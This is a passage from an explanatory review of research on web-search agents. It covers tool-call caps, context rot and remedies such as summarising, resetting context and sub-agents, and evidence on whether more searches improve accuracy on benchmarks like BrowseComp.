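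*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against the maximum number of tool calls for two versions of its 32-billion-parameter agent. One was trained only to imitate example runs, and the other was then also trained with reinforcement learning. Both improved as the cap rose, and the version trained with reinforcement learning pulled clearly ahead once the cap reached 16 calls. The base model, which had neither kind of training, stayed near the bottom. It averaged only about 1.5 tool calls per question, so a higher cap didn't help it.

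On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, the base model scored about 15% without searching. DeepDive beat that score only when it was allowed more than 16 calls. With a lower limit, a person would have done better to ask the base model directly, probably because the agent ran out of calls before it could answer.

Lu and colleagues also tried using the extra budget for repeated attempts. In a single attempt, DeepDive answered 12.0% of 266 BrowseComp questions correctly, taking 36.3 turns on average. When they ran it eight times per question, choosing the most common answer raised accuracy to 18.8%, and choosing the answer that took the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 37.6% of the questions.

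Lu and colleagues suggest that quick answers were more reliable because the agent stops early when it has found something convincing and keeps going when it is unsure. This would also help explain why budget curves flatten. The longest runs tend to be on questions where the agent is struggling, so fewer of them end in a correct answer. Eight attempts still add up to about 290 turns per question.

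### When training makes the runs longer

*MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) presents longer runs as a third way to improve an agent, alongside a larger model and a larger context window. As evidence, it compares the 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker model's results on four benchmarks, including BrowseComp, before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the agent made many more tool calls, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average.

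This experiment differs from raising a cap because reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Training may have taught the agent to write better queries, read pages more carefully or recognise a wrong answer, any of which could raise accuracy without extra searches. The additional calls may be a cause of the improvement, a side effect of it, or both. The MiroMind Team acknowledges that some of the calls contributed little or repeated earlier work.

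A cleaner test would limit the newly trained model to as many calls as the older version used. If most of the gain disappeared, the extra searching would explain it. DeepDive's results come fairly close to such a test, because reinforcement learning hardly lengthened its runs. On the 266 questions, average turns rose 11%, from 32.7 to 36.3, while accuracy rose from 7.5% to 12.0%. At the IterResearch average of 4.5 points per doubling, 11% more turns would add about 0.7 points, far less than the 4.5 points DeepDive gained. That rate comes from a different agent, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the gain came from better searching.

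Whether training lengthens the runs at all depends on what it rewards. MiroThinker's reward covers only the correctness of the answer and the format of the output, so the agent loses nothing by searching for longer. DeepDive's reward also includes a penalty for repetitive queries, which it measures by the overlap between their words:

similarity = words in both queries ÷ words in either query

The searches "Edda Marrick born" and "Edda Marrick obituary" share two of their four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. With a penalty for similar searches, DeepDive made about 14% fewer tool calls, and its accuracy later in training was higher than without the penalty.

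IterResearch's training favours short runs more directly. In a correct run that ends on turn T, the reward for turn t is 0.995 to the power T − t, so the first turn gets a reward of 0.96 in a run of 10 turns and 0.86 in a run of 30. With this discount, the average run took 18.0 turns, compared with 19.1 under the same training without it. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 49.1%, although the BrowseComp score dropped by a point. So training can improve an agent whether its runs get longer, get shorter or stay about the same.

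The four agents are close in size, which makes their scores on the full BrowseComp benchmark easier to set side by side.

| Agent | Parameters | Cap on turns | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMiner | 32 billion | 100 | 33.5% |
| DeepDive | 32 billion | 128 | 15.3% |
| IterResearch | 30 billion | 256 | 37.3% |
| MiroThinker | 30 billion | 600 | 41.2% |

Without DeepDive, the table would seem to show accuracy rising with the browsing budget. DeepDive has a higher cap than DeepMiner but less than half its accuracy. Training data accounts for part of the difference. DeepDive's score rose above 20% when Lu and colleagues switched to harder practice questions, which people had written with a model's help. A chart that connects results from different agents therefore can't show how a larger budget affects any one of them, and across agents, effort and accuracy are only weakly linked.

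### Where more budget stops helping

The clearest plateau comes from a test on a dataset much smaller than the web. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) tested an agent on the records of a fictional bicycle factory. The larger version of the dataset has 64 data tables and a network of 235 linked entries that describe the factory's rules, concepts and tables. The agent can list entries, read them, search their text and run database queries.

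They set caps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tool calls on 258 questions. Accuracy was 63.6% with a cap of 10, rose sharply up to a cap of 30 and then stayed level. The agent used up its budget on 118 questions with a cap of 10 and on 11 with a cap of 30, and its average use settled at about 13 turns. Accuracy levelled off once the agent rarely reached the cap, as expected from the running total.

When the budget ran out, the agent had to answer with whatever it had found, and the scoring counted that answer instead of following the usual rule of marking interrupted runs wrong. With a cap of 10, the agent finished only 140 of the 258 questions (54%) unprompted but scored 63.6%, so at least 24 of the 118 forced answers must have been correct. The agent was also told its budget at the start and warned when it had used about 80%. Someone running searches by hand can likewise tell the AI how many rounds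 to expect and ask for its best answer when time runs out.

The figure of 30 calls won't apply to the web. Dragic and colleagues wrote each question only after a database query had produced its answer, so the agent never had to search for a source that might not exist. On BrowseComp, IterResearch was still making some of its fastest gains well beyond 30 turns.

*K-BrowseComp* describes a smaller test on the web itself. Its standard setup allows each model 10 search calls per question. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 on a sample of 100 questions, accuracy went from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B and from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE.

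This is weak evidence that extra searches are useless. At an accuracy near 28%, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a gain as large as IterResearch's average per doubling. The two models also differed in how often they reached the ten-search cap. On the main set of 300 questions, Gemma's wrong runs averaged 8.1 searches, so a fair number must have ended before the cap. K-EXAONE's averaged 9.45, so most of them used all ten. K-EXAONE therefore had more to gain from a higher cap, and it was the model that improved.

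Changing the search engine affected one model's accuracy more than doubling its searches did. With 10 calls each, Gemma scored 29% using Perplexity's search service and 17% using Exa's, while K-EXAONE scored 12% and 15%, respectively. A person who uses a different search engine from the one in a published test may get quite different results with the same number of searches.

A cap can also change which agent appears best. *DeepStress* replaces the search engine with software that writes one document for each query, and allows up to 100 calls. It records running out of budget separately from giving a wrong answer. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini when all the documents were relevant, accurate and from sources that looked trustworthy.

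| Reasoning effort | Correct |
|---|---|
| Low | 71% |
| Medium | 81% |
| High | 63% |

The high-effort setting had the lowest score of the three, but it ran out of calls in 32.0% of its runs. In the runs it finished, about 93% of the answers were correct (63 ÷ 68). Some of the unfinished questions were probably harder than average, so a larger cap might not have raised the overall score to 93%, but it could well have changed the ranking.

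A cap starts to matter sooner when the sources are poor. When every document came from a source that looked untrustworthy, the high-effort setting ran out of calls in 62.7% of its runs, almost twice as often. A budget that is ample for a question with good official sources may be too small when the agent has to work through unreliable pages.

### Current scores

All four of the agents with about 30 billion parameters date from 2025, and leading models now score much higher. In the MiroMind Team's comparison from that year, the highest BrowseComp score was 68.9%, for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. *K-BrowseComp*, from 2026, quotes 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Zhao and colleagues put the best scores above 90%. When scores are that high, accuracy has little room to rise with a larger budget, so the curve will flatten near the top even if more searching would still help on harder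 questions.

A headline score measures accuracy at a single browsing budget, usually a generous one, so it can't show how the model would do if a person were willing to run only ten searches. *K-BrowseComp* is more informative here because it allows at most ten search calls. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of the 300 main questions correctly, using 7.09 searches on average in the runs it got right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 30.00% correctly.

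*K-BrowseComp* presents the fall from 84.4% to 45.67% as a sign of how hard Korean material is for models. The cap of ten searches may explain part of the fall. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.21 searches in its wrong runs, so many of them must have reached the cap, and nobody tested GPT-5.5 with a higher one.

People also run out of time. *K-BrowseComp* gave four native Korean speakers 60 of the questions, half of them from a model-written set, with one 30-minute attempt at each and no help from language models. They answered 9 correctly and 7 wrongly, and ran out of time on the other 44. GPT-5.5, with its ten searches, answered 26 of the same 60 correctly. Like the annotators who tried BrowseComp, the Korean speakers had no suggested queries, so the result doesn't show how many more they would have solved in half an hour with a model's help.

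## How agents keep searching after their context fills

As a search gets longer, the accumulated text makes agents more likely to give up or guess, even when they have turns left. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developer's report on that model, over 20% of the model's BrowseComp runs exceeded a context window of 128,000 tokens.

A model can become less accurate as the text it must take into account grows, well before its context window is full. Researchers call this context rot. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another open model, describes a substantial loss of accuracy in very long contexts, such as those beyond 100,000 tokens. Most earlier studies of context rot asked a model to find something in one long text. In a search, the text arrives piece by piece, and much of it may come from failed attempts.

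### How long searches end

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on BrowseComp-Plus, xbench-DeepSearch and a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. Each run could last up to 100 turns, and the models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 because their developers usually hide the reasoning needed to judge how each run ended.

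A language model sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. In the first, the agent gives up without a clear answer. In the second, it answers while noting in its reasoning that it hasn't confirmed every condition in the question. In the third, it answers after concluding that its answer meets every condition. In the fourth, it reaches the limit on turns or text and gives no answer. The language model's labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of 300 cases. The table shows the results on BrowseComp when the agents kept all their text, with answers divided into right and wrong.

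| How the run ended | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5.0 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 32.8% | 29.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| Uncertain but right | 2.2% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Confident but wrong | 11.6% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Uncertain and wrong | 33.6% | 19.6% | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| Gave up | 19.8% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 5.2% |
| No answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Xia and colleagues classify a run as an inconclusive failure if the agent gives up or gives a wrong answer it is uncertain about. These failures account for 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's. No run on these questions reached a limit, and Qwen3.5 averaged only 21.7 tool calls, so a cap of 200 turns would not have prevented any of these failures.

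One example question asks who was governor in 2005 of a state that is the most thinly populated in its country, shares its official bird with another state, and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbour. The agent settled on Alaska, although it noticed that Alaska borders no other American state and doesn't share its bird. After briefly considering Wyoming and Montana, it named Alaska's governor and suggested that the question might contain mistakes. The correct answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, a governor in India.

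Agents sometimes stop searching before they reach an answer they are able to find. To check whether difficulty explained why agents stopped, Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model succeeded. Even on questions the model usually got right, many of the failed runs ended inconclusively, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus.

Xia and colleagues also had a language model label each step of a run according to whether the agent was struggling, for example by repeating failed attempts. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively. So were longer runs when the share of struggling steps was similar. They conclude that traces of failed searching make a model more likely to stop. However, harder questions could produce the same pattern, since they cause more struggling,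 longer runs and more failures.

Telling the agent to continue made almost no difference. With up to two such prompts per run, the rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. The remedies that work change the text the model reads.

### What each remedy keeps

Context management means summarising, trimming or dividing the accumulated text so that the agent can keep searching. Suppose the Varnholm agent's context fills up on turn 3, just after it finds that Edda Marrick designed the lighthouse at Skarrow Point.

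The model can summarise its work so far, and the software then starts a new context containing the question and the summary. The Varnholm summary might say that a storm destroyed North Ness, leaving Skarrow Point as the oldest tower, and that Marrick designed it. In *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work this way, the new context also includes the last few turns. The prompt describes the summary as the work of "another agent" and includes an instruction to build on it without repeating it.

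A more drastic method is to delete all the tool calls and results. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with a medical search agent once the text passed a set length, keeping only the question and a brief description of the task. The agent then started again with whatever remained of its budget. On Varnholm, it would have to find the two towers again. Xia and colleagues tested a milder version that keeps the latest tool result, so the agent would still have Marrick's name.

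A third method keeps the last few turns whole and deletes the results of older ones. Xia and colleagues kept three turns, and also tried adding a summary when the text still grew too long. IterResearch's workspace closely resembles this combination.

The fourth remedy is to hand parts of the question to sub-agents. The main agent might ask one to find Varnholm's oldest surviving lighthouse. The sub-agent would search in its own context and return only "Skarrow Point", so the page about the storm would never enter the main agent's context.

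Most of these methods act when the text reaches a fixed length, but some let the agent choose when to act. *Traverse* (2026) describes an agent that is told after every tool call how many tokens it has used. When the search stalls, the agent can fill in a structured memory form, reset its context, and later look up details from the stored memory. *LongSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to combine five such operations. The agent scored 61.5% on BrowseComp while using only a fraction of its 256,000-token window. It tended to delete cautiously, probably because it is hard to tell early in a search which results will be irrelevant.

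### What the remedies gain and cost

Xia and colleagues compared seven variants of these methods, keeping the 100-turn cap. The table gives the BrowseComp results for the main variants. The tool calls include writing summaries.

| Remedy | Qwen3.5 accuracy | Qwen3.5 tool calls | Qwen3.5 runs with no answer | GLM-4.7 accuracy | GLM-4.7 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 21.7 | 0% | 33.8% | 27.7 |
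| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 38.0% | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Discard all but the last result | 44.6% | 40.8 | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3 |
| Keep the last three turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 4.2% | 42.0% | 50.3 |
| Keep three turns and summarise | 48.2% | 46.8 | 17.6% | 44.6% | 50.1 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 30.4% | 44.0% | 65.8 |

Every remedy raised accuracy but made the runs longer. Sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 19 percentage points and added about 36 tool calls per question. Its inconclusive failures fell from 53.4% to 6.4%, but most of the runs that no longer ended inconclusively ran out of turns instead of finding the answer. A higher turn limit might now help, because the agent keeps searching long enough to reach the current one.

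Xia and colleagues therefore see context management as a way of using more computation on a question. A shorter context contains fewer signs of failure, so the agent keeps going. When they had Qwen3.5 summarise its context at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, its inconclusive failures fell from 20.2% to 2.4% and its tool calls rose from 41.7 to 57.7. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. Making 16 extra calls for so little gain would matter to a person working by hand.

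The best remedy varied with the model. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.0. GLM-5.0 scored 60.0% with sub-agents and 54.2% when it kept recent turns and summarised. For GLM-4.7, sub-agents used the most calls but did no better than most of the other methods. Xia and colleagues attribute this to GLM-4.7 being a weaker agent. That explanation is tentative because it rests on three models, and GLM-4.7 scored only 1.2 points below Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp when neither used a remedy.

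The gains varied on the other benchmarks, where inconclusive failures were already rarer. On xbench-DeepSearch, sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 56.2% to 62.0%, while tool calls rose from 12.5 to 29.3. On BrowseComp-Plus, keeping the last three turns raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%, while calls rose from 15.5 to 28.2. The gains may be smaller on very hard questions, since Zhao and colleagues' remedies gained 14.03 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on LoHoSearch.

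*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes tests on BrowseComp in which the software summarised or discarded text once it filled 80% of the context window. The model scored 51.4% without either method. Summarising raised accuracy to at most 60.2% and lengthened the average run to 364 steps. Discarding everything raised accuracy to 67.6%. That was about as high as running several independent attempts in parallel and choosing the one with the fewest steps, but discarding took far fewer steps in total.

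Results on 200 BrowseComp questions for Step 3.5 Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer StepFun, allow a fuller comparison of accuracy and effort. The last column shows how many extra steps each added point of accuracy took, compared with the agent that had no remedy for a full context.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Average steps | Extra steps per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 86 | – |
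| Summarise | 57.0% | 131 | 6 |
| Keep the first and latest parts | 58.0% | 244 | 19 |
| Discard everything | 66.0% | 302 | 13 |
| Several agents | 68.5% | 721 | 33 |

Summarising added the fewest steps per point gained, though it also gained the fewest points overall. Using several agents instead of discarding everything added 419 steps per question and gained 2.5 points. With 200 questions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

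Agents can also combine remedies. *GLM-5* describes an agent that keeps only its recent results and, if the text still passes 32,000 tokens, discards the whole history and starts again. It scored 75.9% on BrowseComp and did better at every budget tested than an agent that only discarded its history.

### Deeper search or a fresh attempt

An agent that discards everything has no findings to build on, so its later steps may amount to a second attempt at the question. StepFun's researchers likewise compare discarding to giving the model several tries, except that the model stops at the first answer that passes its own check.

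A simple calculation shows why this could help even if the agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Let p be the chance that an attempt ends in a confident right answer and w the chance that it ends in a confident wrong one. If the agent starts again after any other ending, and its chances stay the same each time, its eventual accuracy is

p ÷ (p + w)

For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, p is 0.328 and w is 0.116, so accuracy would rise to about 74% after an average of 2.25 attempts. The actual gain would be smaller because questions vary in difficulty, as the repeated attempts on LoHoSearch showed.

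Xia and colleagues tried a similar method with independent runs. They ran Qwen3.5 eight times on each BrowseComp question with no context management, removed the runs that gave up or expressed doubt, and took the most common answer among the rest. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a vote among all eight runs. At 21.7 tool calls per run, eight runs take about 174 calls.

Discarding the context clearly beat summarising it in the tests of both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Step 3.5 Flash, which also suggests that the main benefit doesn't come from building on earlier findings. Lin and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their experience, an overfull context often means that the agent chose a poor plan early and kept following it. Discarding everything lets the agent choose again, and it raised their agent's BrowseComp score from 47.03% to 57.61%. A summary may preserve the poor plan. In the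 question about the governor, a summary saying that the state is probably Alaska could keep the agent looking in the wrong country.

Fresh attempts don't explain all the gains. Xia and colleagues found that summarising did slightly better than their milder form of discarding for both models, although it used more calls and the differences were within the normal variation between runs. They also allowed repeated attempts for agents with and without context management. For the same number of tool calls, the best context management method beat repeated attempts without it on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer runs ended inconclusively, repeated attempts without context management did as well or better.

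An agent that discards its whole context at a reset is in effect starting a new attempt, because no chain of dependent searches can continue when nothing is kept. Step 3.5 Flash took 302 steps this way, about three and a half times the length of its ordinary run. That total reflects the amount of work involved but gives little indication of how many searches depended on earlier ones in sequence.

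### When a person runs the searches

Having a person run the queries doesn't prevent context rot, because the AI still has to read the results. At 2,560 tokens per query, the maximum in the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, the pasted results would reach 32,000 tokens after about 12 queries and 100,000 after about 39. An ordinary research request takes ten to eighty searches, so it could pass both points.

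Pasting search results by hand can also make a model lose its earlier reasoning, a problem that an automated agent avoids. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the model keeps this reasoning when a tool returns a result but drops it when the user sends a new message. The earlier tool calls and results remain. If a person pastes results as ordinary messages, the model may have to work through the whole problem again each time, and may lose track of why it rejected a lead. Other models may behave differently, but asking the AI to state its findings and rejected leads in each visible reply is an easy precaution.

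A person can carry out the remedies without special software. They can summarise the work by asking the chat for an account of it so far, then pasting that into a new chat with the question and the latest results. They can discard everything by opening a new chat with only the question. They can also give one part of the question to a separate chat and bring back only its answer, as a main agent does with a sub-agent. Finally, they can shorten pages before pasting them. The software in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) does this with long Wikipedia articles, keeping only the sentences relevant to the task.

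Turns are easier to count by hand than tokens. When Xia and colleagues had Qwen3.5 summarise every ten turns instead of at 32,000 tokens, its BrowseComp accuracy stayed at 46.6%. GLM-4.7's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% with the same change.

The remedies in the table add to the person's work. On BrowseComp, they roughly doubled or nearly tripled Qwen3.5's tool calls. After a full reset, the AI may also request searches the person has already run, although someone who saved the results can paste them in again.

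The person also has to decide when starting over is worth the effort, and an uncertain answer from the AI isn't reliably a wrong one. Only about 6% of Qwen3.5's uncertain answers on BrowseComp were right, but about two-thirds were right on BrowseComp-Plus. The person may therefore want to check an uncertain answer quickly before abandoning it. If the answer fails the check, opening a new chat is more likely to help than telling the AI to keep looking.

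## Checking whether more searching is what improves the answers

Raising the cap on turns and clearing an agent's context both lengthen its runs and improve its answers, but this doesn't mean that agents that search more answer better than those that search less. Researchers can measure how accuracy changes when they let one agent search more on the same questions, which is different from comparing runs or agents that happened to make different numbers of searches.

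Comparing the accuracy of long and short runs is misleading because question difficulty is a confounder: agents search longer on harder questions and also get more of them wrong. Suppose an agent makes 8 searches on each of 50 easy questions and gets 45 right, then makes 40 searches on each of 50 hard questions and gets 15 right. The short runs are right 90% of the time and the long ones 30%, so searching longer looks harmful. But if the agent had to stop after 8 searches on each hard question, it might get only 2 of them right. In that case, the other 32 searches per question added 13 correct answers.

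Comparing different agents has a similar problem. A stronger model might run more searches because it is more persistent, or fewer because its queries are better. The correlation between the number of searches and accuracy could therefore be positive or negative, and researchers have found both.

### Making one agent search more

The simplest test is to make a model search a set number of times on every question. *AutoSearch* (2026), a paper on training agents to search only as much as a question requires, reports this test for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, one search gave nearly the best accuracy. On Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts, accuracy rose until the third search and then fell. Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because easy and hard questions got the same number of searches.

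Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 search turns. Half of their 1,188 questions had no proper answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the American state. On the answerable questions, accuracy jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. On the others, the model became steadily less likely to decline to answer as the limit rose.

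The same trade-off appeared when Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search. Searching raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models rightly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. A person running the searches could save some of this effort by asking which Georgia the question refers to before searching.

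BrowseComp questions are much harder, so more searching could improve the answers more. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions with three caps, each limiting searches and page openings separately.

| Cap on each tool | Accuracy | Average searches used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 |
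| 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question, because the agent usually stopped on its own when it judged that it had a good answer or got stuck. The higher cap therefore barely tested whether more searching improves the answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then added a count of calls used and calls remaining after every result the agent received. With a cap of 10 calls, accuracy rose to 12.8%, about the same as with a cap of 100 and no count. With a cap of 100 and the count, it rose to 14.6%. These gains are modest, since scores varied by about a point between repeated runs, but two other models also improved.

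Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, used an automated message to keep agents working after their first answer. The message offered a fixed number of extra tool calls and encouraged the agent to try other approaches. For GLM-4.5, which started with a cap of 50 calls, one offer of 50 extra calls more than doubled its tool use, and its accuracy on 100 BrowseComp questions rose from 19% to 27%.

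Another model, Qwen3-2507, had gained nothing when its ordinary cap rose from 15 to 50 calls, because it still stopped early. Repeatedly offering it 15 more calls raised its accuracy from 8% to 18%. But the gains ended for every model, after one offer for GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 and after five for Qwen3-2507, and further offers eventually made the agents less accurate. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reason coherently over very long runs.

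Part of GLM-4.5's gain could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, although all three models improved. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, got almost no benefit from telling newer models to continue. Forcing a model to continue may work best when the model gives up very early or when the message proposes a change of approach.

Changing a model's reasoning effort looks like another test of this kind. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus at three effort settings with the same search engine.

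| Reasoning effort | Average searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.21 | 24.94% |
| Medium | 9.64 | 37.59% |
| High | 18.35 | 42.89% |

The first seven or so extra searches came with a gain of almost 13 points, and the next nine with about 5. However, the model also thought for longer at the higher settings, which may have improved its queries and its reading of the results, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the extra searches.

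### Comparing agents that search more and less

Among the agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025, those that searched more tended to answer more questions correctly. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.94 searches per question and got 10.36% right, while GPT-5 averaged 21.74 and got 70.12% right. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, reports the same pattern. GPT-5.1-search, which averaged fewer than two searches per question, did poorly, and deep-research agents that searched far more did best.

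Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSearch*, again found that agents that took more rounds tended to score higher, this time among 12 newer agents on 203 tasks from everyday life and work. The rank correlation between rounds and score was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both put the agents in the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 rounds and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 and scored 37.1%. There were exceptions, such as Hy3, which took 31.0 rounds but scored lower than Kimi-K3 did with 18.7. Wang and colleagues caution that rounds include actions besides searching, and that comparing models can't isolate the effect of extra searches.

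Liu and Zhu got the opposite result in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026). They ran six open models on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, giving each the same software, documents and search engine. The agents could open any document in full, and a run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes. In the table, recall is the average share of a question's gold documents (those containing the answer) that the agent's searches returned.

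| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Recall of gold documents | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% | 12.8% |

The best agent made the fewest searches and the worst made the most. The rank correlation between accuracy and median searches was −0.77. Accuracy was more strongly correlated, at 0.99, with the share of supporting documents an agent retrieved within 25 searches. Six agents are too few for precise estimates, and Tongyi DeepResearch lost many answers because its context window overflowed. Still, these results make it hard to argue that the weaker agents failed because they searched too little.

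The two correlations may have opposite signs because the agents in the two studies made such different numbers of searches. Several of the 2025 agents made one or two, too few to gather clues scattered over several documents. All six of Liu and Zhu's agents had a median of at least 14, and at that point the quality of the queries may matter more than their number. The questions and the search engine can't explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues used the same questions as Liu and Zhu and, for the figures above, the same search engine.

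That leaves the *LifeSearch* result, where more rounds went with higher scores even among agents that searched a lot. The scoring may explain this. A BrowseComp question has one answer, and once the agent has it, further searches can't raise the score. A *LifeSearch* report has to meet about 20 criteria on average, many of them specific figures, dates or sources, so another search can still raise the score by finding one more. If so, a person who wants a thorough report has more reason to keep searching than one who wants a single fact.

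### What the extra searches found

To see what each search contributed, Liu and Zhu divided every run into episodes, each made up of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next. They counted an episode as productive if it retrieved a new document that supported the right answer. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes were unproductive. Most of these returned no supporting documents, and the rest returned only ones the agent had already retrieved.

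The searches are less wasteful than that sounds. A question has only 6.1 supporting documents on average, so in a run of 30 searches, about six at most can add one. Even a perfect searcher would therefore score about 80% unproductive by this measure. The measure also doesn't count searches that help by ruling out a wrong candidate. On Varnholm, the page about the storm at North Ness helped by eliminating a lighthouse.

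The agents retrieved 47% to 70% of the supporting documents within 25 searches, and found roughly half of those in the first five. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct runs. But their last new piece of evidence came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in correct runs, so most of the extra length produced no new evidence.

In about half to two-thirds of the wrong runs, the agent never retrieved a gold document. Liu and Zhu regard the long tail of these runs as reasonable, since the agent keeps searching while it still has no answer. But it needs better queries, and more of the same won't help. For example, gpt-oss-120b nearly repeated its previous query 5.0% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for the other agents.

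Other failures happen after the search has succeeded. Kimi K2.6 had already retrieved a gold document in 52.0% of the questions it got wrong, and the other agents had done so in 36% to 48% of theirs. More searching is unlikely to fix an answer that an agent got wrong after finding the right document.

### Comparing agents on the same question

Because all six agents answered the same questions, Liu and Zhu could remove the effect of difficulty by comparing the agents on each question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and only 2.2% of the time when they didn't. The 2.2% figure also suggests that the models could rarely answer from memory.

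When agents disagreed about an answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. Cutting 14 searches wouldn't necessarily have made the others right, because an agent that finds the answer can stop searching while the others continue. Liu and Zhu accept this reading and describe a high search count as a symptom of a failing run. The pattern held when they left out runs that ended without an answer, so runs that hit a limit before answering don't explain it.

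One of their examples shows that the quality of the searching can matter even when the number of searches is nearly the same. The models had to name the official bird of a state, using clues about the state's capital, population, governor and borders. Kimi K2.6 tried one state after another and reached the right one, Idaho, after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 made 38 searches but misread the clue about the borders, settled on Uttarakhand in India and explained away the clues that didn't fit. GLM 5.1 was better overall, but Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 questions that GLM 5.1 got wrong.

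Liu and Zhu also tested four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions using a commercial search service on the open web. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy (64.0%) with the fewest calls (about 65 per question). DeepSeek V4 Pro made the most calls (81) and scored 61.5%. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 42.5% and Qwen3.5 scored 30.5%. The correlation between accuracy and the number of calls was only 0.12.

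The open web has no marked documents, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer. The share of questions for which an agent had enough facts correlated with its accuracy at 0.99. This is weaker evidence than the test on the fixed collection, because it covers only four agents and depends on a model's judgments of what counts as enough. Longer browsing can also turn up leaked benchmark answers, which led Anthropic to slightly lower its published BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6.

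### The estimate that 20 searches are nearly enough

Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86.3% to 92.4% of each agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, and a limit of 40 would preserve 97.0% to 99.8%. An agent that scores 74.1%, as GLM 5.1 does, would still score at least about 64% with 20 searches. If these estimates hold, a person running the queries could stop at 20 and keep most of the agent's accuracy.

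They didn't stop any runs to get these figures. Instead, they looked back at the complete runs and calculated

A(K) = (F(K) + M) ÷ N

Here A(K) is the estimated accuracy with a limit of K searches, and N is the number of questions. F(K) is the number of correct runs in which a gold document had appeared by search K. M is the number of correct runs in which no gold document appeared, which the formula counts as correct at any limit.

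The estimate assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer it gave in the full run. Liu and Zhu point out in a footnote that cutting runs off may lower accuracy further. An agent may not recognise the right document when it first appears, or may need more searches to confirm the other conditions in the question. The following example uses three invented runs that all end in a correct answer.

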